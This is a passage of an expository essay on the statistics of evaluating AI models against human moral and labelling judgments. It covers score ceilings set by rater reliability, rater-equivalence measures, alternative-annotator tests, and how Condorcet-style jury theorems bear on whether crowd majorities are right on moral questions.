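The attenuation formula turns reliabilities into correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set of answers × reliability of the other)

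A predictor that gave the exact population mean for every item would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. Its expected correlation with the key is √0.945, or about 0.97, and no other predictor can be expected to do better. A rater outside the 40 has an expected correlation with the key of √(0.30 × 0.945), or about 0.53. The expected correlation between two individual raters is √(0.30 × 0.30), the original 0.30.

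| Raters in the key | Reliability of the key | Best attainable correlation | Correlation of one other rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.945 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Even when the key is a single rater's answers, the ceiling is 0.55, the square root of the pairwise correlation of 0.30. The ceiling is always higher than the pairwise correlation unless people agree perfectly. Adding raters to the key soon brings the ceiling close to 1, but another individual's score cannot exceed 0.55, because her own ratings stay as noisy as before. A model whose true correlation with the population means is 0.80 would score about 0.78 against the key of 40 raters, compared with 0.53 for the individual.

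The ceiling of 0.97 applies to predictors that have no access to the 40 raters' answers, because the mean of those answers is the key. A reliable key can still contain a bias that the whole population shares.

The same reasoning sets a minimum for errors. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 of its standard deviation. The standard error in the survey by Strimling and colleagues was 0.32, so a model that predicted every population mean exactly would still miss the survey's means by about 0.26 points on average. GPT-4.5's average miss was well above that, so a better model could still get a lower average error on the survey.

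### The ceiling for labels

When the answer key uses one randomly chosen person's label for each question, the best strategy is to give the most common answer every time. The expected accuracy on a question is then the share of people who give that answer, and the ceiling for the benchmark is the average of these shares.

Suppose a benchmark has three yes-or-no questions, on which 95, 75 and 55 percent of people give the majority answer. The ceiling on a score is the average of these, 75 percent. Two random people agree 90.5, 62.5 and 50.5 percent of the time on the three questions, or about 68 percent overall. The same gap appeared earlier with the act that 70 percent of people call wrong, and it can also arise with more than two options. If the shares of people choosing each option are p₁ to p_K and the largest is p_max, two people agree with probability p₁² + … + p_K². This sum can't exceed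 p_max, because replacing one factor in each square with p_max never lowers the sum, and the result equals p_max since the shares add up to 1.

A majority label raises the ceiling, as averaging does for ratings. If the key on the same three questions is the majority answer of three randomly chosen people, the most common answer in the population matches it about 99, 84 and 57 percent of the time, which raises the ceiling from 75 to about 80 percent. The ceiling is still below 100 percent because the majority of three people often differs from the population's on a close question.

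### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

These calculations use the true shares, which researchers rarely know. Estimating them from a few votes makes people seem to agree more than they do. If 60 percent of people would call an act wrong, three people chosen at random will all agree 28 percent of the time and split two to one otherwise. The majority's share of the three votes averages 76 percent, so a researcher who treated the sample shares as the true ones would overestimate the ceiling by 16 points on average.

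In *Scruples*, Lourie and colleagues addressed this problem by treating the votes on each item as draws from unknown population shares. They used the whole dataset to estimate how these shares typically vary from item to item. They combined this estimate with each item's votes to infer which shares were plausible for that item, then calculated how well a predictor that knew the shares would score against the recorded labels.

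A choice between two actions with five voters shows the effect of such an inference. If every possible split in the population were equally likely beforehand, a five-to-nil vote would imply that about 86 percent of people favour the winning option, not 100 percent. The dataset supplies a better starting assumption, which raises the estimate if most items are close to unanimous and lowers it if most are divided.

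Researchers can calculate the estimate from the votes alone, before anyone has built a good model. The language models that Lourie and colleagues tested fell well short of the estimated ceiling on the anecdotes from Reddit and came closer to it on the simpler choices between two actions. The method treats the votes as independent, which is a weakness because forum members can read each other's verdicts. If they copy them, the votes will look more unanimous than separate judgments would, and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

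Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined how much such estimates depend on the method. The main data are the GoEmotions texts, which have emotion labels from 3.41 annotators each on average. For a single text, the lowest possible error is one minus the share of the most common answer. Inoshita also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits a predictor's error through the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are. With K possible answers, the entropy is

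H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

and the error rate e of any predictor must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If people's answers to an item split 70, 20 and 10 percent, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. The smallest error rate that satisfies Fano's inequality is then about 0.29, slightly below the exact minimum of 0.30. With two possible answers, the two limits are equal. The Fano limit is never tighter than the exact one, but researchers can use it as a separate estimate of the ceiling to check the exact limit. Applying it to each item and averaging the results gives a tighter limit than applying it once to the average entropy.

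The estimate of the lowest possible error depended heavily on the estimator. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimate was 0.258 when calculated directly from the recorded shares and 0.391 when calculated with NSB, which corrects for small samples. A public classifier had an error rate of 0.388, so it could improve by 13 percentage points according to the first estimate and not at all according to the second. Inoshita tested both estimators on 100 simulated datasets with a known minimum error. The direct estimate was always too low and the NSB estimate was always too high, which suggests reporting the range between them.

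Inoshita also tried to separate careless labelling from real ambiguity. The only conclusion that held after allowing for carelessness and the choice of estimator was that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's error on GoEmotions was unavoidable. This minimum is cautious because carelessness, though it may reveal nothing about how ambiguous a text is, is also unpredictable to a model and so lowers the best score attainable against careless labels. The study covers emotion, offensiveness and irony, not moral judgment, but a moral dataset with three annotators per item would have the same difficulty.

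### Reading a score against the ceiling

On the three-question benchmark above, where each label comes from one person, a model that scores 72 percent exceeds the 68 percent agreement between two people. This is an ordinary result, because the model only has to pick the more common answer often.

Once a model scores close to 75 percent, these labels can no longer distinguish it from a better model. Researchers who want to measure further progress need more respondents per question or a different standard.

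A score above the ceiling on a small test may be luck. Suppose that three-quarters of people give the majority answer to each of 100 questions. A model that always gives that answer has an expected score of 75, but it will score 80 or more about 15 percent of the time. With thousands of questions, a five-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. More likely, the test labels leaked into the training data or the researchers estimated the ceiling badly. Inoshita treats any score above the ceiling as a warning sign and rules out the conclusion that the model is superhuman. That rule is reasonable when the answer key consists of people's answers, because better judgment than theirs would not raise the score.

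Programs that classify brain recordings have exceeded a supposed ceiling on accuracy. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) trained programs to sort recordings into normal and abnormal. Earlier researchers had conjectured a limit of around 90 percent, by analogy with how often experts agree in routine practice, and the best earlier accuracy that Zhu and colleagues cite from other teams was 89.8 percent. Zhu and colleagues reported 99.0 percent on the same benchmark. The likeliest explanation is that agreement in routine practice was a poor guide to the reliability of this benchmark's answer key, because the recordings had been selected to suit machine learning. But the test set had only 276 sessions, and the researchers used the benchmark to refine their method, so some of the gain may come from fitting it too closely. On a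 larger and more varied collection they reached 86.7 percent, which they described as close to the assumed ceiling set by inter-rater agreement.

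## How many respondents a model is worth

Rater equivalence converts a model's score into the size of a panel whose combined answers score equally well. This shows how the model compares with the usual alternative of asking several people, while comparing its score with the ceiling shows only how much room for improvement is left. Resnick and colleagues developed rater equivalence from earlier measures in polling and economics, including the equivalent number of observations.

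### From a score to a number of people

The method needs several people's labels for every item. It has five steps:

1. Pick one or more respondents at random as the evaluation panel. Their labels are the answer key.
2. Pick k of the remaining respondents as the benchmark panel and combine their labels into one answer per item.
3. Score the benchmark panel's answers and the model's answers against the same evaluation panel.
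4. Repeat this for up to 200 random splits of the respondents and average the scores.
5. Do the same for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plot the benchmark panels' average score against k, and find where this "power curve" reaches the model's score.

No respondent is on both panels in the same split, so a benchmark panel's score can't be inflated by matching its own members' answers. The shared key in step 3 also matters. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing a model's correlation with everyone's majority vote to one person's correlation with another person, because the majority vote is less noisy than a single person's answers.

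Suppose that 70 percent of people give the majority answer on every yes-or-no question in a benchmark. One person then matches another 58 percent of the time. The majority vote of three people matches another person 61.4 percent of the time, and the majority vote of five does so 63.5 percent of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, two people do no better than one, and four do no better than three. A model that finds the majority answer on 80 percent of the questions matches a person 62 percent of the time. Interpolating between the results for four and five people, that is equivalent to about 4.3 people. Resnick and colleagues interpret such a fraction as a mixture, here five people on 30 percent of the questions and four on the rest.

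A model that gives the majority answer to every question scores 70 percent. No finite panel scores that high, so the model's rater equivalence is infinite, even though it predicts only which answer is more common.

The number of labels per item limits the size of the panel. If each item has ten labels and one is set aside for evaluation, the largest panel has nine people, and researchers can only report that a model beating this panel is worth at least nine. The curve also flattens as panels grow, so a small change in a good model's score can change its estimated worth by several people. Estimates for good models are therefore uncertain, and with few items they tend to be too high.

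### Why one rater at a time

The evaluation panel in step 1 could be one person or the majority of several. Where no independent standard exists, Resnick and colleagues argue for scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. If every label is a valid judgment, the value of an answer depends on how many people agree with it. Agreement with a randomly chosen person measures this, but a majority label doesn't record how large the majority was.

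In their counterexample, 60 percent of people would label each item positive, and a classifier always answers "positive", so it agrees with 60 percent of people. It scores 64.8 percent against the majority vote of three people and 68.3 percent against the majority vote of five. As the panel grows, the score approaches 100 percent, although 40 percent of people disagree with each answer.

The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that on each of 35 percent of the items, 90 percent of people would answer "positive", and on each of the rest, 30 percent would. A classifier that always answers "positive" agrees with a random person 51 percent of the time, and one that always answers "negative" does so 49 percent of the time. Against majorities of three, they score 48.1 and 51.9 percent, so the classifier that agrees less often with a random person scores higher. This happens because taking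 a majority raises the share of "negative" labels from 70 to 78 percent on most items, while the share of "positive" labels on the other items rises by less, from 90 to 97 percent.

A moral benchmark scored against the majority answer likewise gives a model as much credit for agreeing with 55 percent of people on a divisive question as for agreeing with 95 percent on an easy one.

Scoring against individual raters can make sense even when a correct answer exists, if mistakes on obvious cases do more harm. A hospital that misses a tumour may face more legal trouble if 90 percent of radiologists would have caught it than if only 60 percent would have.

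For numerical ratings, the average squared error against a panel's individual members is larger than the squared error against the panel's mean by the variance of the members' ratings. This follows from the identity behind the diversity prediction theorem. Resnick and colleagues write that the two errors are equal, which is not quite right, but the variance adds the same amount to the error of every model and every benchmark panel, so it doesn't change the rankings or the rater equivalence.

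### When the correct answer is hidden

The case for single raters weakens if each question has one correct answer that nobody can observe and every mistake is equally bad. Resnick and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no finite evaluation panel guarantees an accurate score. In one of their simulations, raters mislabel 20 percent of the positive items and 30 percent of the negative ones. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time scores 74 percent against a single rater and 88 percent against the majority vote of five.

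Larger panels come closer to the true score here, but they can still put two classifiers in the wrong order. Resnick and colleagues construct an example with three kinds of item:

| Share of items | Raters who are right | Classifier A is right | Classifier B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

Classifier A is right on 74 percent of all items and classifier B on 64 percent. A scores 61.5 percent to B's 61.4 when the answer key is a single rater, but B scores 63.3 percent to A's 63.1 when the key is the majority of three raters. Most of A's lead in actual accuracy comes from items that nearly split the raters, and the majority of three is right on only 56 percent of those. B does best on items where the majority is right 97 percent of the time, so it gets credit for nearly all of its correct answers there.

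Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the score differences in such reversals are small. They also think the problem is uncommon, because researchers can usually observe a correct answer eventually if there is one. Moral questions may be an exception, because even if they have correct answers, there is no equivalent of a biopsy to reveal them. In that case, rater equivalence still measures how many people it takes to predict other people's answers as well as the model does, but this may differ from how many it takes to be right as often as the model.

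### Attacks, news and upvotes

None of the paper's three case studies is a moral benchmark, though the first comes close. It tests an early classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, on Wikipedia comments, each with personal attack or harassment labels from 10 to 20 people. The classifier estimates the probability of an attack label. It was worth 4.24 raters before calibration. Resnick and colleagues calibrated it by adjusting its probabilities to match how often people gave the label, which raised its rater equivalence to 7.63. Calibration barely changed how well the classifier ranked comments by how likely they were to be attacks, so the gain came almost entirely from better probabilities.

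Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who presented the classifier in 2017, found that it outperformed groups of three raters but not groups of five. They used the majority judgment of ten raters as the answer key and a sample with extra comments from blocked users. Resnick and colleagues used one rater at a time as the key and a random sample of 2,000 comments, and they attribute the different result to these two choices. Their estimate is also imprecise, because the power curve is nearly flat around seven raters.

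The second case study concerns 1,377 news events. Thirty crowd workers judged how credible each event was, and a classifier used the language of tweets to predict how many of them would call it "certainly accurate". The classifier sorted events into four bands, but the share of workers who gave that label was only 83.1 percent in the top band, compared with 77.7 percent in the bottom band and 79.7 percent overall. The classifier's rater equivalence was 0.48, which means that one could do as well by asking a single person about 48 percent of the events and assuming the average for the rest.

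In the third, people saw pairs of images from Reddit and chose the one they preferred, and the "classifier" predicted that they would choose the one with more net upvotes. It was worth 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. Votes from thousands of people can therefore predict individual preferences less well than a poll of three. One likely reason is that Reddit's voters were not comparing the two images and could see how others had voted.

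### How bad combining flatters a model

All three estimates depend on how the researchers combine the benchmark panel's labels. Resnick and colleagues score probabilities with cross-entropy, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label the evaluation rater chose, so a confident mistake receives a very large penalty.

Using the frequency of a panel's labels as a probability gives a far too confident estimate when the panel has only one person. If two of three people call a comment an attack, the estimate is 67 percent, but a single person's label always gives 0 or 100 percent. In the news data, one "certainly accurate" label should raise the estimate only from 79.7 to 81.4 percent, and one label of the other kind should lower it to 73.1 percent.

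Resnick and colleagues get such figures from a method they call the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which predicts an item's next label from other items with the same pattern of labels. If 90 percent of the other items with two positive labels and one negative received another positive next, the method estimates a 90 percent chance of a positive. They prove that, given enough items, no other way of combining the labels scores better under cross-entropy.

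With this method, Reddit's upvotes were worth 2.39 people. With simple frequencies, they were worth 11.41, and small panels did worse than random guessing. The upvotes predicted people's choices equally well in both cases, but the figure was higher with simple frequencies because that method made the panels' predictions worse. A claim that a model beats a panel of ten therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers combined the ten answers.

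### A shortcut for mean ratings

For ratings on a scale, a rough rater equivalence needs no simulation. Let v be the variance of individual ratings around the population mean, averaged over the items, and let m be the model's average squared error from the population means. If the respondents are independent draws from the population, averaging k of them divides the variance by k:

expected squared error of a panel's mean = v/k

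The panel and the model are equally accurate when v/k = m, so the model is worth

k = v/m respondents

If respondents' answers have a variance of 4, a model with a squared error of 0.4 is as accurate as the average of a panel of ten respondents. Noise in the answer key doesn't affect this comparison as long as the key comes from respondents outside the panel, because it adds the same amount to the panel's error and the model's.

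The number of respondents, n, matters when researchers take the model's error directly from a benchmark, because they can observe only the respondents' mean ratings, not the population means. If the model had no access to those ratings, its observed squared error M is on average m + v/n, where m is its true squared error and v is the variance of individual ratings, so researchers should subtract v/n first. With 40 raters per item and a variance of 4, v/n is 0.1. An observed error of 0.5 then implies a true error of 0.4, which makes the model worth ten people. Without the correction, the estimate would be eight. By this method, GPT-4.5 was worth very roughly six participants in the survey by Strimling and colleagues.

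The shortcut assumes that a panel simply takes the mean of its ratings, which is not the best way to use a small panel. If one person gives a scenario a 9, the population mean is probably lower, because extreme ratings are often partly idiosyncratic. A better estimate moves the panel's mean toward the average rating of all scenarios, and moves it further when the panel is small. Let T be the variance of the population means across items. With the best such adjustment, the panel's expected squared error is 1/(1/T + k/v), and setting this equal to m gives

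k = v/m − v/T

The correction is proportionally largest for poor models. A program that gives every scenario the same average rating has a squared error of T. If T and v are both 4, this program is worth one respondent under the shortcut and none under the corrected formula. The model with an error of 0.4 falls from ten respondents to nine.

Suppose answers are scored against an independent standard, and the population's mean misses that standard by b on every item. A panel of k respondents then has an expected squared error of b² + v/k, where v is the variance of individual answers. This error never falls below b², so a model whose expected squared error is below b² beats panels of every size.

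In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) develop a related measure for researchers who use a language model to simulate survey answers. Simulating more answers narrows the margin of error, but simulating too many makes it so narrow that it often misses the real population's value. The largest number of simulated answers for which the margin still includes that value as often as it should reflects how many real respondents the model can stand in for. In their experiments, this number varied between models and between subject areas.

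### Testing a key with a second panel

No model can outscore an aggregate that is also the answer key, but a model may still estimate the population mean better than a small panel does. Scoring both against a second panel, drawn independently from the same population, can show whether it does.

Suppose the variance is 4 and five people set the original key. Their mean has an expected squared error of 4/5 = 0.8 from the population mean. The model's error is 0.4, so it is worth ten people. The researchers then recruit twenty new respondents, whose mean has an error of 4/20 = 0.2, and score both the old key and the model against the new mean.

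| Answers | Expected squared error, first panel as key | Expected squared error, second panel as key |
|---|---|---|
| First panel's mean | 0 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Model | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The model must lose on the first key, but it wins on the second. In general, it wins on the second key if m is less than v/n, where n is the size of the first panel. This is equivalent to the model being worth more than n people. The second panel can be as small as one person per question, but a smaller panel makes the comparison noisier and so requires more questions.

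An observed error M below 2v/n on the first panel's data already suggests that the model is closer to the population mean than the key is, because M is on average m + v/n. In the example, M is 1.2 and 2v/n is 1.6. This inference requires a good estimate of the variance and a model that has never seen the first panel's ratings. A model that had memorised them would have a very small error on the first key, but it would predict the second panel's ratings no better than the first panel does.

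Without an independent standard, this is the only statistical sense in which a model can beat an aggregate of respondents. It is not very surprising when the panel is small, because text written by millions of people may contain more evidence about average opinion than five ratings do. But the model has only estimated what people think on average, so a large enough panel will always match it unless the model's estimates are perfect.

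### Replacing one annotator

Researchers compared cheap labels with expensive ones before language models could supply them. In *Cheap and Fast*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected labels from paid non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for five language tasks, such as recognising emotions and judging how similar two words are. On all five, the non-experts' labels agreed closely with existing expert labels. Rater equivalence can measure how many non-experts one expert is worth, with the expert in the model's place and non-experts on the benchmark panel. If other experts wrote the key, though, the result is the number of non-experts needed to match one expert's agreement with other experts, who might share a mistake.

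*ACORN* (2024), a study of how to rate explanations of commonsense reasoning, added a language model to panels of human raters. The model brought the majority vote closer to the original labels when there were fewer than three people, but not when there were more, and it sometimes moved the vote further from them. Even in the best case, adding the model helped less than adding another person.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal rule for when researchers may use a model instead of recruiting another annotator. The test requires at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one annotator and count, for each item, how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Whichever has the higher count gets a point, and both get one if they tie. For ratings, the point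 goes to whichever is closer to the others' ratings.

A statistical test then checks whether the model's share of points exceeds the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the test for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and pass the model if it wins against at least half of them. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method.

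This test shows whether a model can replace one person, while rater equivalence estimates how many people the model is worth. A model worth two people and a model worth fifty could both pass the test, and the allowance means that a model slightly worse than one person could pass too. The test also cannot show that a model is better than all the annotators together, because Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect score by returning the annotators' own majority vote or, for ratings, their mean.

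*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets where different people label different items. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if the results show with statistical confidence that disagreement rose by less than 10 percent. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed.

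On *Scruples*, one of the datasets, agreement among the three human labels was 0.38, where 0 is chance. It rose to 0.45 when a label from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them. Two of the three pairs in the mixed panel include the model, so its agreement with people must have been roughly 0.49. Richie and colleagues produced the same pattern in their simulations.

A model can pass against a whole pool of annotators and still fit some of them poorly. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

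Omar and colleagues could compare passing the test with being correct on only one dataset, a set of photographs with separate reference labels. The average annotator labeled 94 percent of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with the annotators was a good guide to accuracy on this dataset because the annotators were nearly always right. As Omar and colleagues acknowledge, the test cannot detect errors that the model and the annotators share.

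## Jury theorems and when a crowd's answer is right

Agreement with a group is evidence of being right only if the group is usually right. Omar and colleagues could check this for their photographs because they had reference labels, but moral questions have no such labels. Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a group is right, given assumptions about how often its individual members are right. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first one in 1785.

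### Condorcet's theorem

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann set out the theorem in modern form. It has four assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options by majority vote.
- One option is correct, and the vote does not make it so.
- Everyone has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is above one half. This probability is a person's competence.
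- The votes are independent, so one person's being right or wrong doesn't change the chance that another is right.

If these hold, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. (The group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.) For n people,

probability that the majority is right = sum, over every i above n/2, of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

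where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i people are right. With three people and p = 0.6, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

Adding two people to a group of odd size changes the majority's answer only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. This corrects a group that was wrong by one vote or spoils the answer of a group that was right by one vote. The ratio of corrected to spoiled answers is p to 1 − p, so adding people helps when p is above 0.5. When p is 0.6, the ratio is three to two. Growing from one person to three then corrects 14.4 percent of the answers and spoils 9.6 percent, which raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 percent.

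If p is below one half, the ratio reverses and every addition makes the majority less likely to be right. The table shows how often the majority is right at three levels of competence. List and Goodin (2001) calculated most of the figures for 0.6 and 0.51 in *Epistemic Democracy*.

| People | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 52.7% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 55.7% | 7.4% |
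| 101 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 73.7% | nearly 0% |

At a competence of 0.4, a group of 11 is therefore wrong about 75 percent of the time and a group of 101 about 98 percent of the time. At 0.51, the theorem still implies that a large enough group is almost certain to be right, but a panel of the size that most benchmarks use is hardly better than one person.

### Correlated errors

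Answers given in secret can still be dependent, because two annotators who have never met may have read the same misleading article. Dietrich and Spiekermann list several such common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as heat or noise. Common causes usually make errors correlate positively, so when one person is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

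For averages, the cost of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose that each person's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and that any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With r = 0 this is σ²/n, the usual result for independent people. For any other r, the crowd's mean is as variable as the mean of a smaller number of independent people:

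independent people the crowd is worth = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r between people's errors is 0.1, ten people are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. The number approaches 1/r as n grows, so no crowd with this correlation is equivalent to more than ten independent people. Each error has a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ², and a shared part, with variance rσ². Averaging cancels the private parts but not the shared part, which acts as a bias on any one question, even if it averages zero over many questions. The same limit applies to language models whose errors correlate.

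When any two people's votes have a correlation of 0.1, a large crowd's majority vote can be much more or much less accurate than that of ten independent people. Suppose that everyone is right 60 percent of the time, but that each person copies a single opinion leader with probability 0.316 and otherwise judges alone. Any two followers' votes then have a correlation of 0.1 (0.316 squared). When the leader is wrong, only about 41 percent of a large crowd is right, so the majority always sides with the leader and is right no more often than one person.

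Now suppose that nobody copies anyone, but the questions differ in difficulty. 51 percent of people are right on three-quarters of the questions, and 87 percent are right on the rest. Competence again averages 0.6 and the correlation is again about 0.1, but the majority of a large enough crowd is right every time. A measured correlation between annotators therefore doesn't determine how accurate their majority label is.

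### Common evidence and shared prejudice

Theorists have tried to restore independence by holding the common causes of people's votes fixed. If people do not influence each other directly, then among cases with the same evidence and circumstances, one person's vote gives no information about another's. Condorcet's conclusion then follows again if voters are more likely to be right than wrong in every kind of case.

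That condition is hard to meet because of what Dietrich and Spiekermann call a "fundamental tension between independence and competence". Votes are plausibly independent only if one specifies the circumstances in detail, but in some of those circumstances most people go wrong, such as a trial where a sincere-looking witness lies. Across all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but then their votes are not independent, because a lying witness misleads them all at once.

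Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution weakens the assumption about competence. It requires only that favourable circumstances be at least as common as equally unfavourable ones, so a competence of 0.7, for example, must occur at least as often as one of 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral.

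Suppose that each person has a 70 percent chance of being right on 80 percent of questions, but only a 30 percent chance on the other 20 percent, where the evidence is misleading. Overall, one person is right 62 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 almost exactly 80 percent. Adding more people beyond that makes practically no difference. On the misleading questions, however, accuracy falls from 30 percent for one person to 8 percent for a majority of 11 and nearly zero for a majority of 101.

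A prejudice that most of a population shares has the same effect as misleading evidence. People may still be usually right on most questions but usually wrong on the few that the prejudice affects, and on those a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong answer.

### Unequal people and more than two answers

The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If one person with a competence of 0.9 is joined by two with 0.6, the majority of the three is right 79 percent of the time, so the most competent member would do better alone. The majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the members are independent and their average competence stays above one half, but adding a member doesn't necessarily make the majority more accurate.

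Many moral benchmarks offer more than two answers. List and Goodin extend the jury theorem to plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins. They assume that each person is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows, even if each person's chance of choosing it is well below one half.

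A crowd's accuracy can rise slowly with its size. If each person picks the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright 41 percent of the time among 11 people, 69 percent among 101 and 97 percent among 1,001. A panel of 11 is therefore barely better than one person, who is right 40 percent of the time. If there are four options, with probability 0.4 for the correct one and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, the correct option wins outright 87 percent of the time among 101 people.

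A large group can choose wrongly even when its members do better than random guessing. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) imagine four options, of which the correct one attracts 30 percent of people, a popular mistake attracts 40 percent, and the other two attract 15 percent each. People choose correctly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but a large group almost always picks the popular mistake.

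Dietrich and Spiekermann report a theorem by Michael Morreau that the median answer of a large group on an ordered scale is almost certainly right if the probabilities of rating too high and too low differ by less than the probability of rating exactly right. Suppose that an act deserves a middle grade, which 25 percent of people give it, while 40 percent rate it too low and 35 percent too high. The median is almost certainly right, because the two error rates differ by only 5 points, which is less than 25. If the act deserves the lowest grade, nobody can rate it too low, so more than half of the people must give exactly the right grade. The median on a scale of appropriateness is therefore least trustworthy at the ends, where the worst and best acts belong.

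Taking the mean requires an even stronger assumption. The mean of many independent estimates converges on the truth if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this condition suspicious. Assuming it rules out the kind of shared error that a critic of popular morality has in mind.

### The dispute over moral questions

Some critics hold that the theorems cannot apply to moral questions because those questions have no correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the theorems need a correct answer only in a weak sense. It must not depend on the group's size, discussion or vote, but it need not exist independently of human beings. A standard that a society constructed for itself before the vote would be enough.

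Epistemic democrats value democracy at least partly for its ability to find correct answers, so they accept that such answers exist. Robert Goodin and Spiekermann both write in this tradition. List and Goodin take no side on whether democracy should aim at truth, but conclude that if there are political truths to track, all the standard voting rules track them well in large electorates. In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, Hawthorne uses strengthened versions of Condorcet's theorem to argue that at least some votes serve to identify the policy that will best promote the public good.

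The philosopher David Estlund also believes that moral questions have correct answers. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he uses "moral truth" to mean only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, whatever anyone thinks. He holds that democracy's authority rests partly on a modest tendency to decide well. But he rejects the jury theorem as the explanation for that tendency, and a chapter of his *Democratic Authority* (2008) is titled "The Irrelevance of the Jury Theorem".

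Estlund's main objection is that people can easily do worse than a coin flip, because they answer from systematic views instead of guessing. If those views are bad, they can be wrong every time. Voters who are consistently racist or sexist, for example, would probably do worse than chance on any question that involves race or sex. This is his reply to the argument, which defenders can make, that people who know nothing about a question would do no worse than chance, so a little knowledge should lift them above one half. He adds that being barely better than chance would not be enough, and that the results for many options are less striking than those for two.

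Estlund's argument shows that the assumption of competence above one half needs a defence, but not that competence is below one half. Goodin and Estlund suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. If 60 percent of a large electorate votes for one option, and voters are independent and equally competent, then their competence on this question is about 0.6 if the majority is right and about 0.4 if it is wrong. One then has to judge only which number is more believable. Some philosophers favour a principle of charity, on which other people are normally more likely to be right than wrong. A charitable observer will find a competence of 0.3 harder to believe than one of 0.49, and so will trust a 70 to 30 majority more than a 51 to 49 one.

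Goodin and Estlund leave open whether charity is justified and describe cases in which it is not. If 90 percent of voters support one side of a racially charged proposal, and 90 percent of voters are white, the result may reflect race more than the truth. When the United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution by 88 votes to 2, the most likely explanation was that nearly all the senators relied on President Johnson's fabrications. A very large majority can therefore be a sign that the votes were not independent.

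The defenders' best reply to Estlund is the weaker assumption about competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann can accept that people in some times and places do worse than a coin on questions of race or sex, as long as such cases do not outweigh those in which people beat a coin by the same margin. They also expect discussion to improve judgment more often than it harms it, because it spreads evidence that only some people had. Estlund also places his hopes in discussion. But the reply gives up the claim that large majorities are nearly infallible, and with it any assurance about a particular moral question, since people cannot tell in advance which questions are misleading.

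*Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) reviews the field and calls for more empirical testing. Researchers can measure competence on trivia or medical diagnoses by comparing people's answers with the correct ones. For moral questions, they would first need an answer key that both sides of the dispute accept, and they can't use the respondents' majority answer as that key.

### Past majorities

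Critics of moral majorities often point to history. In 1959, Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by a similar margin. If denying women the vote was always unjust, the 1959 majority was wrong, and Goodin and Estlund's method puts the voters' competence on this question at about one third. The voters also had a common interest and upbringing, so their votes were hardly independent.

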